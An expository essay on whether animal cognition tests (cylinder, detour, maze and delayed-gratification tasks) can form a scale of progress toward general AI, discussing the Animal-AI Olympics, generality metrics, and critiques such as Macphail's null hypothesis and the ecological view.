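# Can animal cognition tests measure gradual progress toward general AI?

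## What animal cognition tests measure and what a scale of AI progress needs

Comparative cognition studies how different species, including humans, learn, remember, reason and decide. Most of its subjects cannot talk, so it relies mainly on animal cognition tasks. These are experiments, usually without language and with food as the reward, in which success is meant to show a particular ability, such as remembering a place or holding back an impulse. Since the late 2010s, some AI researchers have given such tasks to artificial agents, partly because the tasks seem to rank abilities from simple to advanced. Rats learn mazes, some crows use tools, and children do both and then go to school, so a machine's place in that ranking might show its progress from year to year. Whether the scores can be used this way depends on what the tasks measure in animals and what a scale of progress requires.

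### How a task is built

An experimenter cannot explain a problem to a raven, so they use food instead, putting a piece of meat where the raven will try to get at it. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) lists three principles behind the usual design. First, the animal must already have the basic functions that the task assumes: it can move, tell shapes and colours apart, and want the reward. Second, beyond those functions, it must need the ability under study to succeed. Third, the experimenter must remove or control anything else that could cause success or failure.

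Experimenters spend most of their effort on that last principle. A rat that can smell food at the end of a maze arm doesn't need to remember where the food is, so experimenters mask or wipe away scent. *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate* reports a cylinder test in which odour cues were removed after every fifth training trial and every third test trial. People can also give cues unintentionally. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioners' posture. Fear can instead lower scores, since a bird alone in a strange room may fail because it is frightened.

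Learning is harder to control for than smell. A cat in a puzzle box tries many things, hits the latch by accident, gets the food, and is quicker next time. Psychologists call this operant conditioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, researchers are regularly expected to rule out such associative learning before they credit an animal with anything more elaborate. One precaution is to use an unfamiliar apparatus and count only the first encounter with it. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) applies these rules to artificial agents in a simulated arena, and describes first-encounter scoring as standard practice. Another precaution is to present the same problem in several versions, with different objects or movements, so that researchers don't mistake a memorised movement for understanding.

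Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026) controlled for both smell and habit in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*. They gave 16 elephants a detour task, in which the subject must move away from visible food to reach it. The food sat in a box with one open side, and the elephant had to curl its trunk round to the opening. After four trials with the opening in one place, the experimenters turned the box. The average time from first touching the box to entering it rose from 2.2 seconds to 8.2, which suggests that the elephants had been repeating a learned movement. On the first trial with the opening on a completely new side, no elephant went straight to it, so they were probably not following scent from a distance.

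Even when an animal passes a test on its first trial, the result does not show how it did so. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reviews an experiment in which chicks saw a goal through a barrier, then had to turn their backs on it and choose among four compartments, two of which led to it. When roboticists built the same set-up, 22 of 24 robots chose correctly with no stored map or other internal record of where the goal was. Success therefore does not establish that a chick keeps the hidden goal in mind, although it may do so. Many philosophers now reject the rule that the simpler explanation should be preferred by default. A pass is evidence for an ability to the extent that the experimenter has ruled out specific alternative explanations.

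### The cylinder task

The cylinder task is the most common test of inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an impulsive or previously learned response to reach a better outcome. In *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) reviewed 143 papers on inhibitory control and found the cylinder task or a variant of it in about 31% of them. The standard protocol comes from *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014), which used it to compare 36 species.

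The experimenter first puts a piece of food in the middle of an opaque tube that is open at both ends and lies side-on to the animal. The animal learns to get the food by going round to an open end, and moves on to the test once it has done so correctly on four of five consecutive trials. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube of the same size. The animal can now see the food straight ahead but can hardly see the wall in front of it, so it has an urge to reach for the food directly. A trial is correct if the animal goes round to an end as before, and an error if it bumps the tube. The score is the percentage of correct trials out of ten.

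The argument depends on the opaque stage, which shows that the animal knows the way round. A bump against the clear tube should then mean that the animal knew what to do but could not stop itself. There are quite a few other reasons an animal might bump into the tube, and the inference is only as strong as the case against them.

Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor...*, tested 38 parrots of four species, which made the correct detour on 45% of trials. The researchers then rewatched the videos to see where each bird had first touched the tube. Many touches were nowhere near the food, and counting only touches aimed at the food as errors raised the average to 57%. In the last five trials, none of the great green macaws' errors were aimed at the food. Those birds had plainly learned the solution and were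 exploring the tube or were bored with it, and they got the walnut even if they touched the tube first.

The birds also improved over the trials. A ten-trial average therefore mixes restraint with speed of learning, so two species with equal restraint could get different scores if one learns faster. Drug experiments on marmosets, small South American monkeys, also suggest that learning affects what the task measures. Lowering serotonin in the front of the brain impaired detours while the animals were learning the task, but not once they had learned it. The task may measure restraint only in its opening trials, in which case most of the standard score comes from later trials that don't measure it.

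An animal can also fail because it does not apply what it learned on the opaque tube to the clear one. In marmosets, damage to one part of the frontal cortex impaired restraint and damage to another impaired this transfer, so the two problems are separable. Age also matters. The birds tested from the two lowest-scoring parrot species were all one year old, and human infants between about six and twelve months old have trouble reaching around transparent barriers. An animal that has never encountered glass or clear plastic may have to bump into it to learn that it is solid.

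Success is also ambiguous. Van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019), in *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, tested 62 pheasant chicks on the cylinder, trained them on a different transparent barrier for ten trials, and tested them on the cylinder again. The barrier stayed in one place for some chicks, so the same turn always worked, and switched sides for the others. The chicks with the fixed barrier improved more on the cylinder afterwards, although nothing in their training should have given them more self-control. In the elephants' case, they entered a transparent box as quickly as an opaque one, but Hope and colleagues think habit is a likelier explanation than restraint, because the sight of food may not strongly tempt an animal that relies more on smell and touch.

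Researchers also disagree about what to call the ability. MacLean and colleagues call it self-control. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, denied that their results give insight into the evolution of self-control, and Loyant and colleagues follow him in using the word only for choices between two options where the better one has a drawback. By that definition, the cylinder task tests something narrower, the ability to stop a movement. The task still gives reasonable evidence about impulse control if researchers use animals already familiar with transparent objects, look at early trials, and sort them by the direction of the error. A percentage score alone is much weaker evidence, but that score is what would go on a scale.

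### Three other common tasks

Object permanence is knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. One test uses newly hatched chicks that have become attached to an object. The experimenter moves the object behind one of two screens, and sometimes one of the screens is too small to hide it. A chick that then searches behind the screen that is big enough seems to know both that the object still exists and where it must be.

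A radial maze has a central platform with arms leading off it, often eight, and food hidden at the end of each. The most efficient strategy is to visit each arm once. An animal that keeps returning to arms it has already emptied shows poor spatial memory, provided it cannot smell which arms still hold food.

Delayed gratification tasks offer a small reward now or a larger one later. Suter, Radford and Houston (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Self-control*. The experimenter adjusts the delay until the animal picks the two rewards equally often, then records that delay as the animal's wait time. Average wait times in their table range from about 5 seconds in pigeons to about 2 minutes in chimpanzees.

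### Agents, language models and general AI

In AI, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, taking actions more often if they lead to high numerical rewards. The agent Beyret and colleagues describe is a simulated ball in a walled arena. It observes its own speed and a grid of coloured pixels from a single camera. At each step it can push forwards, backwards or not at all, and turn left, right or not at all. It gains points for food, and in a timed trial it loses a small fraction of a point at every step.

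In theory, this is similar to a hungry rat. But animal researchers take for granted that their subjects have basic abilities, such as avoiding a wall or pushing a box, and nobody can assume this of a new agent. The agent therefore needs training, which first-encounter scoring was meant to exclude. Machine learning researchers commonly train an agent on many mazes and test it on new mazes of the same sort, but a comparative psychologist would regard the practice mazes as a flaw in the experiment.

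A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that produces text and can be made to choose actions. It has no body or appetite, so to give it a cylinder task, a researcher has to decide how to show the scene, which actions to allow, how much of the history to keep and what the prompt should say. These choices make up the interface, and a poor interface can make a capable model fail, just as an ill-fitting tube can make a capable bird fail.

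General AI means an AI system that can handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks about as well as a person or better. No single task could show that a system has this breadth, so any scale made from animal tasks has to combine several.

### Four requirements for a scale

A set of task scores amounts to a scale of progress, and one that can give warning, only if it meets four requirements.

A scale of AI progress must measure the same ability in every subject. Psychologists divide this requirement into construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and measurement invariance, which means that equal scores reflect equal ability in every group tested. A test can have construct validity in one species and lack it in another. In the A-not-B task, an animal watches a person move food from the usual hiding place to a new one, and must then search in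 the new one. The Asian elephants in the comparison by MacLean and colleagues did worst of all the species on this task. But the task depends on watching human hands, and Hope and colleagues argue that it may not have suited animals for whom sight is a secondary sense. Loyant and colleagues report a similar case in New Caledonian crows, which were more likely to pass after training in following food that a person moved. The same test can place such different demands on two species, and a language model differs from a crow much more than an elephant does.

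The levels must also have a defensible order. It sounds obvious that waiting longer for a larger reward shows more self-control. Suter and colleagues show that it is not obvious at all. They suppose that a foraging animal does best by maximising the energy it gains per second, after subtracting what it spends. There is then a critical delay, past which the small, immediate reward is the better choice:

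critical delay = (A × h₂ − h₁) / (1 − z)

A is the ratio of the large reward to the small one, h₁ and h₂ are the seconds needed to eat the large and the small reward, and z is the extra energy the animal burns by eating the small reward instead of sitting still, as a share of the energy in that reward. In one experiment with common marmosets, the large reward was three times the small one and took 18 seconds to eat, compared with 8 for the small one. Because z is tiny, the critical delay is about 3 × 8 − 18 = 6 seconds. The marmosets waited 14.4 seconds on average. The usual scoring counts the additional 8 seconds in their favor, but under the model they are a mistake. Suter and colleagues would instead score animals by how close they come to the predicted delay. The model is simple and leaves out, for instance, anything the animal might learn while it waits, but anyone who ranks subjects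 by wait time still needs to show why waiting longer is better.

Ranking different tasks is even harder. A designer who ranks tool use above object permanence might justify this by the age at which children manage each, how many species pass each, or whether one ability depends on the other. These criteria may give different rankings.

A scale of AI progress must separate weak systems from strong ones. A test cannot do this when scores cluster near the bottom (a floor effect) or near the top (a ceiling effect), and animal tasks have both problems. In the review by Loyant and colleagues, great apes score close to 100% on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks but only about 24% on the swing-door task, in which pushing the door nearest the food knocks the food out of reach. None of the three monkey species tested succeeded at the swing-door task. Ceiling effects are the greater worry for AI. Ravens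 have scored 100% on the cylinder task, and it cannot rank two AI systems that both match that score.

A scale could meet every other requirement and still fail to give early warning. For that, the score must be a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the outcome it is meant to predict. If the worry is a system that can carry out a long research project unsupervised, detour scores would help only if they rose in a recognisable way before that ability appeared, early enough for someone to act, and did so consistently across generations of systems. They might instead rise later, because a model trained on text could learn to write working software before it could get around a simulated fence. Or they might rise because a developer had trained an agent on fences, without its other abilities changing. To find out, researchers would need dated records of both the task scores and the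 feared capability across many successive systems, and animal experiments cannot supply those records.

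## The view that animal-level tasks are steps toward general AI

In 2019, researchers from AI and philosophy announced a competition in which artificial agents would attempt the kinds of tests psychologists give animals. *The Animal AI Olympics*, by Crosby, Beyret and Halina, describes animal-level intelligence as a "natural stepping stone on the path towards human-level AI". Matthew Crosby, an AI researcher, and Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, developed this view with Murray Shanahan of the AI company DeepMind, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, the psychologist Lucy Cheke and others.

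In 2019, the program AlphaZero could learn a range of board games to a better than human standard, but it could not pick up a new game without extensive retraining. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues concluded in *The limits of machine intelligence* that chess and Go do not require general intelligence after all. They defined general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of mental resources on a wide range of tasks, and by that definition they put bees, migrating birds and crows well ahead of the machines of the time. If they were right, comparing AI with crows was a better way to measure its progress toward general intelligence than comparing it with chess grandmasters.

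Spread over several papers, the argument comes to this:

1. Human reasoning rests on a grasp of objects, space and cause that many other animals share.
2. Animals can use this grasp in situations they have never met.
3. Tasks without language can isolate it.
4. These tasks come in easier and harder versions, so they can show progress long before a machine reaches human level.
5. Machines, too, must acquire these abilities before they can acquire the rest of human intelligence.

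The group seldom states the last step outright, but calling animal-level tasks a stepping stone assumes something like it. In their report on the competition, Crosby and colleagues propose starting with the "simple" problems and building up from there. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020), Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues hoped that agents with a good grasp of the physical world might finally be ready to tackle language.

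### Objects, space and cause

In the sentence "The falling rock smashed the bottle because it was heavy," any reader can tell that "it" means the rock. Replacing "heavy" with "fragile" makes "it" mean the bottle. AI researchers call such pairs Winograd schemas and have long used them to test for common sense. Shanahan and colleagues ask what a reader must already know to get them right. To know what a rock is, you have to know what an object is. Falling involves motion and space, and smashing involves cause. They conclude that language depends on this knowledge, and that the knowledge doesn't depend on language, since animals show it too.

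A few general principles also seem to apply to many everyday situations. One, which Shanahan and colleagues call the obstruction principle, is that the surface of a solid object stops other solid objects from passing through. It explains why a squirrel has to crack a nut, why you have to open the fridge, and why seeds stay in a cup while you carry it. Together with the principle that things fall unless something stops them, it explains how tables, stairs and stacks of blocks support things. An agent that had grasped the obstruction principle could handle all of these, unlike one that had only learned to crack nuts.

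In a chapter for the OECD on AI in the workplace, Cheke, Halina and Crosby give the example of a cat that sees a mouse run into a tunnel. The cat may wait at the entrance, run round to the other end, dig, or reach in with a paw. No single learned response would produce all these different movements, but each makes sense only if the mouse is still in the tunnel.

This is a good reason to think that people and many animals share some basic knowledge and that people use it when they talk, but a weaker reason to think that a machine must get that knowledge in the same way. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, struggled with common-sense inferences, and they suggested that systems trained on text alone might never fully match people at them. Language models now deal easily with sentences about rocks and bottles, without first having moved such objects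 around.

### Situations the animal has never met

The experimenters who tested elephants turned the box to check whether the animals had just memorised a movement, and a similar change can test whether an animal understands cause. Shanahan and colleagues describe an experiment in which rooks were given a trap-tube, a transparent tube containing food and a stick. Moving the stick in the right direction brings the food out, while moving it the other way drops the food into a trap. Once the rooks had learned one tube, the experimenters gave them others with the same working parts in a different arrangement. A bird that had only linked a particular sight with a particular movement should have failed. Only some of the rooks succeeded within a few trials, and a bird that needs several attempts may be learning the new tube from scratch, only quickly.

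Tests of object permanence face the same problem. In the simple version, the animal watches food disappear into a cup and then looks for it there. It could pass by learning to search wherever it last saw food, without understanding that the food still exists. In the harder version, the experimenter puts the food in one of three containers and then swaps that container with an empty one. The animal then has to work out where the hidden food has moved.

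Shanahan and colleagues want to hold artificial agents to a stricter standard than most AI research used. They would rather train an agent on a completely different task that involves hidden objects, then give it the standard animal test with no further practice. An agent that needs more training at that point has failed. They would not be impressed by an agent that was trained to find food in one style of container and then found it in another. This strictness gives the tasks their value, because the more the test differs from the training, the harder it is to explain a pass by anything other than the ability being tested.

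### Testing for a task and testing for an ability

Hernández-Orallo had already drawn the general distinction in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016), subtitled "From task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement". A task-oriented test measures how well a system does something that matters in itself, such as playing chess or labelling photographs, and any method that works is acceptable. An ability-oriented test uses a task as evidence of something else, such as spatial memory, that should help with many other tasks. If the task is to guide a simulated ball to simulated food, reaching the food has no value in itself, so a perfect score achieved by a shortcut is not evidence of the ability being tested.

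Beyret and colleagues illustrated the difference with mazes. They trained two agents with the same learning algorithm and settings. One practised on randomly generated mazes of a single type, a two-by-two grid. The other practised without mazes, in arenas with randomly scattered walls, and moved on to arenas with more walls each time it reached an 85% success rate. They then tested both agents on four kinds of maze.

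| Maze | Agent trained on scattered walls | Agent trained on 2 × 2 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 64% | 99% |
| 3 × 3 | 70% | 78% |
| Scrambled | 53% | 55% |
| Circular | 39% | 41% |

A task-oriented test would have covered only the first row, and the maze problem would have seemed solved. The other rows show that little of that 99% reflected a general ability to navigate mazes. As Beyret and colleagues stress, the score of the agent trained on walls fell much less as the mazes grew less familiar, but it never did better than the other agent on any of them. The experiment therefore shows that a high score on a familiar maze is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones, but not that varied training produced a better navigator.

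The ability-oriented approach requires the same trained agent to take every test, whereas many AI benchmarks of the time let researchers retrain the algorithm for each task. The organisers also have to keep the tests secret, because developers who know a test can build a system to pass it. Researchers can no longer credit a result to the learning algorithm alone. If two agents trained in different practice arenas, the arenas may explain why one beats the other, so Beyret and colleagues say that researchers should compare algorithm and training together.

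Even in a test without language, an agent has to see and steer before it can show that it remembers anything. Shevlin and colleagues point out that an animal with poor impulse control may fail a test meant to measure a different ability. The group addresses this problem by including many easy tests as checks. If an agent climbs three ramps in a row to reach food but can't climb one, it probably got lucky. If it can't climb ramps at all, its failure on a harder task that includes a ramp doesn't show how well it reasons.

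### Measuring generality

Those checks work only if researchers look at results category by category. An overall average would hide them. Beyret and colleagues sorted their tests into ten categories, from basic food retrieval to causal reasoning, and recommended giving each agent a profile of scores. Crosby and colleagues then summarised the profile from the competition, whose final version had twelve categories, with two numbers. One is the mean of the category scores, which shows how well the agent does overall. The other is the standard deviation, which shows how unevenly it does:

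standard deviation = √(average of (category score − mean)²)

For the same mean, an agent with a lower standard deviation counts as more general.

Suppose a test has ten categories and one agent scores 40% in each. Its mean is 0.40, and its standard deviation is 0 because every score equals the mean. A second agent scores 100% in four categories and 0% in the other six. Its mean is also 0.40, but four scores are 0.6 above the mean and six are 0.4 below it. The average squared difference is therefore (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24, and the standard deviation is √0.24, or about 0.49. The two agents would tie in a ranking by average score, even though only the first has some success in every category.

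An agent with a mean score of m can have a standard deviation of at most √(m × (1 − m)), which is 0.49 for a mean of 0.40. Crosby and colleagues plotted every entrant against this ceiling and against a lower line, which marks the standard deviation of an agent whose scores are spread evenly over a range. If that range runs from zero to twice the mean, the line is at about 0.23 for a mean of 0.40. Only two entrants fell on the general side of the lower line, and they also had the two best results.

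The measure is easy to compute, but it can easily mislead. An agent that scores zero in every category has a standard deviation of 0, the same as a perfect agent, so the standard deviation is meaningless without the mean. Members of the same group pointed out deeper problems. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) lists three assumptions behind any measure of this kind: that 75% in one category is worth the same as 75% in another; that the designer has divided the tasks into the right categories, since a different grouping can give a different result; and that the categories are about equally difficult.

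They propose a different definition, on which an agent is general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty. To apply it, a researcher gives each task a difficulty, h, and plots the agent's success rate at each difficulty. The area under that curve is the agent's capability, C. A second quantity, M, is the area under the curve after multiplying each success rate by its difficulty, so successes on hard tasks add more to it. Then:

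spread = √(2M − C²)

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that succeeds at every task up to a certain difficulty and fails at every harder one has a spread of zero, so it is as general as possible.

This measure can reverse the ranking of the two agents in the example. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with the ten categories in order from easiest to hardest, the agent that scores 40% throughout has C = 4 and M = 20, so its spread is √(40 − 16), or about 4.9. If the other agent's four perfect scores are in the four easiest categories, it also has C = 4, but M = 8, so its spread is √(16 − 16) = 0, which makes this pure specialist perfectly general by this measure. If its perfect scores are in the four hardest categories instead, M rises to 32 and the spread to about 6.9, the largest possible for that capability.

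The 2021 definition is better for a scale of progress. If an agent is general in this sense, we can tell from its position on the scale that it can do every easier task and no harder ones. But this requires knowing how difficult each task is, and the order of difficulty has to be the same for every agent tested.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested this on existing data, and the order often held only loosely. In one test, ten rats had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. The number of smells poorly predicted whether a rat would succeed. Most of the rats performed almost the same at every level, although having more smells to remember should make a trial harder. In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most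 of the people, because they solved difficult series of the kind they were built for and failed simple series that followed another pattern. In a third, people and macaques identified distorted pictures. Both stayed above 60% on the easiest pictures, which none of the six neural networks did consistently.

The results for machines are the stronger evidence against treating the tasks as an ordered series of steps. An agent can pass hard tasks and still fail easier ones, so researchers can't assume that success on a hard task means it can do the easier ones. The group's broad test batteries would at least reveal these gaps, but the scores still wouldn't represent successive steps.

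### Do the oldest abilities have to come first?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get adult-level performance from a computer at draughts or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that natural selection has improved animals' ability to see, move and find food over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning evolved recently. Abstract reasoning feels hard to people because they are not very good at it, but it need not be hard for a machine.

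Animal tasks are worth studying because researchers who judged AI only by what people find difficult would miss the abilities that people find too easy to notice. Crosby and colleagues made this point at the end of their 2019 announcement, saying that after great progress on the hard problems it was time to tackle the easy ones.

The order in which abilities evolved is a bad reason to treat animal tasks as the first steps toward general AI. Moravec argued that the order of difficulty for machines is roughly the reverse of the order in which the abilities evolved. If he is right, a machine may win a chess title long before it can find a hidden object, and a low score on animal tasks would not show that a system was far from human-level reasoning. Consistent with this view, the systems that have advanced furthest since 2020 started from text.

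Defenders of the view can reasonably drop the appeal to evolution and argue instead that some abilities depend on others. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that an agent can't reliably find food unless it can recognise food, and the idea of a container similarly depends on Shanahan's obstruction principle. Such an order would apply to any learner, whatever its history. It supports some rankings among the animal tasks, but the stepping-stone argument also needs a link from those tasks to mathematics, programming or planning a research project, which the order doesn't provide. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also expect the dependencies to form a graph with many branches, and they describe working it out as a research programme for years to come.

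Despite these objections, animal tasks can still show that an AI system lacks part of general intelligence. A system that could not keep track of objects, for example, would not be fully general, whatever else it could do, because much ordinary work involves objects. But systems do not have to pass these tasks early, and repeated failures are little evidence of how soon the other parts of general intelligence will arrive.

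The group's own writings allow this reading. In 2019, Shevlin and colleagues thought that passing the tasks would be an important first step, but acknowledged that general AI might require only bigger networks and more computing power. Cheke and colleagues accepted that AI could develop far beyond its abilities at the time without common sense, though they expected it to remain a specialised tool. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) emphasise comparing AI with humans and other animals without overstating or understating the similarities.

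Cheke and colleagues argued that a grasp of objects and their uses, including objects that are out of sight, is the minimum an agent needs to move from PowerPoint to Google Slides without retraining. Researchers could test this claim by looking for an agent that switches easily between unfamiliar programs but fails well-controlled tests of object permanence. If such an agent exists, then at least this piece of office work does not depend on the ability that chicks show when they search behind the right screen.

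## The view that minds cannot be ranked on one scale

The idea of "animal-level" AI depends on animals having levels of intelligence. Goldfish, rats and chimpanzees would have to sit at different points on one scale, with people above them, so that a machine could pass each in turn. Some psychologists have denied that such a scale exists since the 1960s, and philosophers now make a similar case about machines. Most of these critics think that minds differ in too many ways to rank, but one of the best known thought that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intellect at all.

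### Branches of a tree

In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman gave the same learning problems to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In one problem, serial reversal, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and then the experimenter repeatedly swaps them. Rats got better at switching as the reversals went on, but Bitterman concluded at the time that goldfish did not. He labelled each species' behaviour on each problem "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles, for example, were ratlike on spatial problems and fishlike on visual ones. He then generalised about what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

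William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell replied in 1969 that no such scale exists. The psychologist Macphail (1987) sets out their argument in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. The scale is a relic of the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, an idea that goes back to Aristotle and that biologists gave up when they accepted Darwin. Evolution produces a branching tree, and every living species is at the tip of a branch. Rats and goldfish, for example, descend from a common ancestor, rather than one from the other, and both lines have been evolving ever since. Living species are therefore not stages on the way to humans, and an experimenter cannot reconstruct how intelligence evolved by testing one fish, one reptile, one bird and one mammal.

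Macphail thought this view was plainly right, but he still saw a use for comparing species. If goldfish and rats form simple associations equally well but only rats improve at serial reversal, then that improvement must require something more than simple association. This would be worth knowing about rats regardless of how they are related to fish.

Other psychologists tried to keep the idea of higher and lower levels without ranking all species on one scale. Greenberg, answering Campbell and Hodos, defended anagenesis, the concept that evolution brings improvement and animals can reach higher or lower grades. Macphail argued that this would make sense only if intelligence grew in the same way in every lineage, by adding mechanisms in a fixed order, each dependent on all the earlier ones. Researchers could then place any species by how far along the series it had got. If lineages took different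 paths, one species might still solve a wider range of problems than another, and Macphail was willing to call it more intelligent, but the two would not be at different stages of the same development.

The stepping-stone argument needs the same condition, and facts about ancestry can't refute its claim that some abilities depend on others. But Hodos and Campbell remove an easy justification for the ranking, that minds simply come in the order fish, rat, monkey, human.

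### What food-storing birds remember

A second argument against a single scale starts from what animals use their minds for. The psychologist Robert Lockard wrote in 1971 that what researchers had called intelligence looked like a collection of special abilities, each evolved in response to a problem in the animal's surroundings. Birds that store food are the standard example.

Clark's nutcrackers and marsh tits can remember more than 100 hiding places after several months, according to Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, and few people could do anything like it. Chickadees and titmice hide almost every item in a different place. In *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023) cite laboratory and field evidence that these memories last for at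 least four to six weeks. The birds seem to remember the places and not just search likely spots. *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds* reports that chickadees with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory, hid as many seeds as other birds and searched for them as often, but in the wrong places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that western scrub jays also keep track of what they hid and when, and don't go back for a worm once it has had time to rot.

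Nutcrackers rank above humans on a test of remembering hiding places and far below us on a test of almost anything taught in school, so it is hard to place them on a single scale of minds. On the ecological view, each test suits one species' way of life, so neither is the real test of a mind.

Researchers have also made the stronger claim that storing birds evolved better spatial memory than their non-storing relatives, but the evidence for it is much weaker. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes the early comparisons as equivocal, partly because the species also differed in their bodies. According to *Adding the neuro to cognition*, the clearest difference was that storers relied more on a feeder's position when its position and colour pointed to different places. Later studies contradicted even this finding. Great tits, which don't store food, also preferred position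 after several visits to a rewarded place, and mountain chickadees, which do store it, preferred colour in another task. The hippocampus of storing birds grows with storing experience, so experience may explain some of the difference between brains. *Memory and brain in food-storing birds* (Brodin and Bolhuis, 2008) notes that critics consider both the better memory and the larger hippocampus unconfirmed.

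If a small bird can outdo people at a demanding memory task, then ability at one task is a poor guide to general rank, however the bird acquired its memory. This argument against ranking minds on one scale doesn't depend on the ecological theory's stronger claim that the mind is a set of separate tools, which remarkable feats alone can't establish.

Macphail attacked the theory with results from the radial maze. Rats are very good at avoiding arms they have already emptied, and are just as efficient when working for water as for food. This counts against the ecological explanation, which was that food in a rat's natural habitat runs out quickly, so rats evolved a tendency to go somewhere new after eating. Water stays where it is, so by that reasoning thirsty rats should tend to go back to the same arm. In 1981 a team found that pigeons did badly in the maze and concluded that they had poor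 memory for places. Four years later, other researchers made fairly minor changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the first team's rats.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail thought that most reported differences between species might prove unfounded, as the pigeon's supposedly bad memory had. In a 1982 survey of the experiments, he found no convincing demonstration that any nonhuman vertebrate was more intelligent than any other. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he argued for accepting what the experiments seemed to show, the null hypothesis that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intellect, either in kind or in degree. Species would differ in kind if one had a mental mechanism that another lacked, and in degree if one used a shared mechanism more efficiently. He considered humans the exception, perhaps only because we have an inborn capacity to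 acquire language, which helps us with every other sort of problem.

The argument depends on how failures are interpreted. If one species solves a problem and another does not, the second may be less intelligent, or it may see the apparatus badly, have wings where the task calls for hands, or have little interest in the reward. Macphail called these other factors contextual variables. Experimenters can't make them equal across species, since it makes no sense to ask whether a goldfish is exactly as hungry as a rat, but they can vary them. If one species fails at every level of hunger, with every reward and every version of the apparatus, while another succeeds throughout, a difference in intellect becomes the best explanation. Hardly any researchers had done the large amount of work this requires.

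One of Bitterman's examples concerns disappointment. When rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets got only 16, they became slower than rats that had never had more than 16. Goldfish that had been swimming for 40 worms did not slow down when they got only four. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and fish do not. But when the reward drops from strong to weak sugar water, rats show the effect in their drinking but not in their running speed. Young rats show it clearly with milk and only marginally with pellets. Bitterman later found that goldfish could link a colour with the direction of a line shown on it, a kind of learning he had thought they were incapable of.

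Macphail also had a reason to expect such different animals to share one kind of intellect. Causes precede their effects in ponds and forests alike, so a general mechanism for forming associations would help animals in any habitat learn which events predict others.

Macphail's view also threatens a scale of AI progress, but because it implies that goldfish and chimpanzees do not differ in intellect, rather than that minds differ along too many dimensions to rank, as the ecological view holds. An AI system that matched a goldfish one year, a pigeon the next and a chimpanzee the year after would have gained no intellect along the way, though perhaps better vision and steadier control. The one large step would be language, and language models start with it.

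Few researchers accept the whole hypothesis. Most of the commentaries published with the 1987 paper were hostile. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, called Macphail's standard of proof unfair, because it requires consistent reports of failure and journals seldom publish failures. A more basic problem is that the experiments may have failed to show differences only because they were too small or too crude. Calling the theory a "null hypothesis" is not a reason to believe it until someone refutes it.

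*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) reviewed a later collection of papers on the question and found that nearly all supported Macphail's view on differences in kind. Most rejected his view on differences in degree, especially if these include how fast a species learns or how flexibly it uses an ability. For instance, Bastos and Taylor argued in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) that research on birds shows intelligence varies between species.

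That outcome supports the idea of a scale better than either extreme does, because a scale could measure shared abilities that come in different amounts. But Macphail would still require researchers to rule out differences in perception, movement and motivation before they treat a difference in score as a difference in intellect.

### More than one cognition

In the 2020s, Bräuer and her co-authors revived the ecological argument in a broader form. They object to the assumption of "one cognition", which holds that cognitive skills rise and fall together in other species because they do in humans. They examine three species they know well.

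Dogs are outstanding at communicating with people and will follow a pointing finger to hidden food. Their grasp of the physical world is ordinary, and wolves are better at using causal cues to find food. Even their social skill is narrow, since they cooperate poorly with other dogs. Chimpanzees can tell what a rival has seen, yet they have trouble using a helpful pointing gesture. Orangutans, which live largely alone, outdo chimpanzees on tests of inhibition. Bräuer and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees face so much competition for food that grabbing it quickly benefits them. If so, a poor inhibition score may reflect a useful habit. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools but have not outperformed other members of the crow family on most other physical problems, although they did better than carrion crows in one study. They also don't seem to understand that a partner can help them get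 food.

People do worse than other animals on some cognition tests. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, sees an empty one opened, and may then switch to the remaining door, which wins two times out of three. Pigeons learned to switch on nearly every trial, while people kept switching on some trials and staying on others. Chimpanzees have also waited longer for extra food than human adults did.

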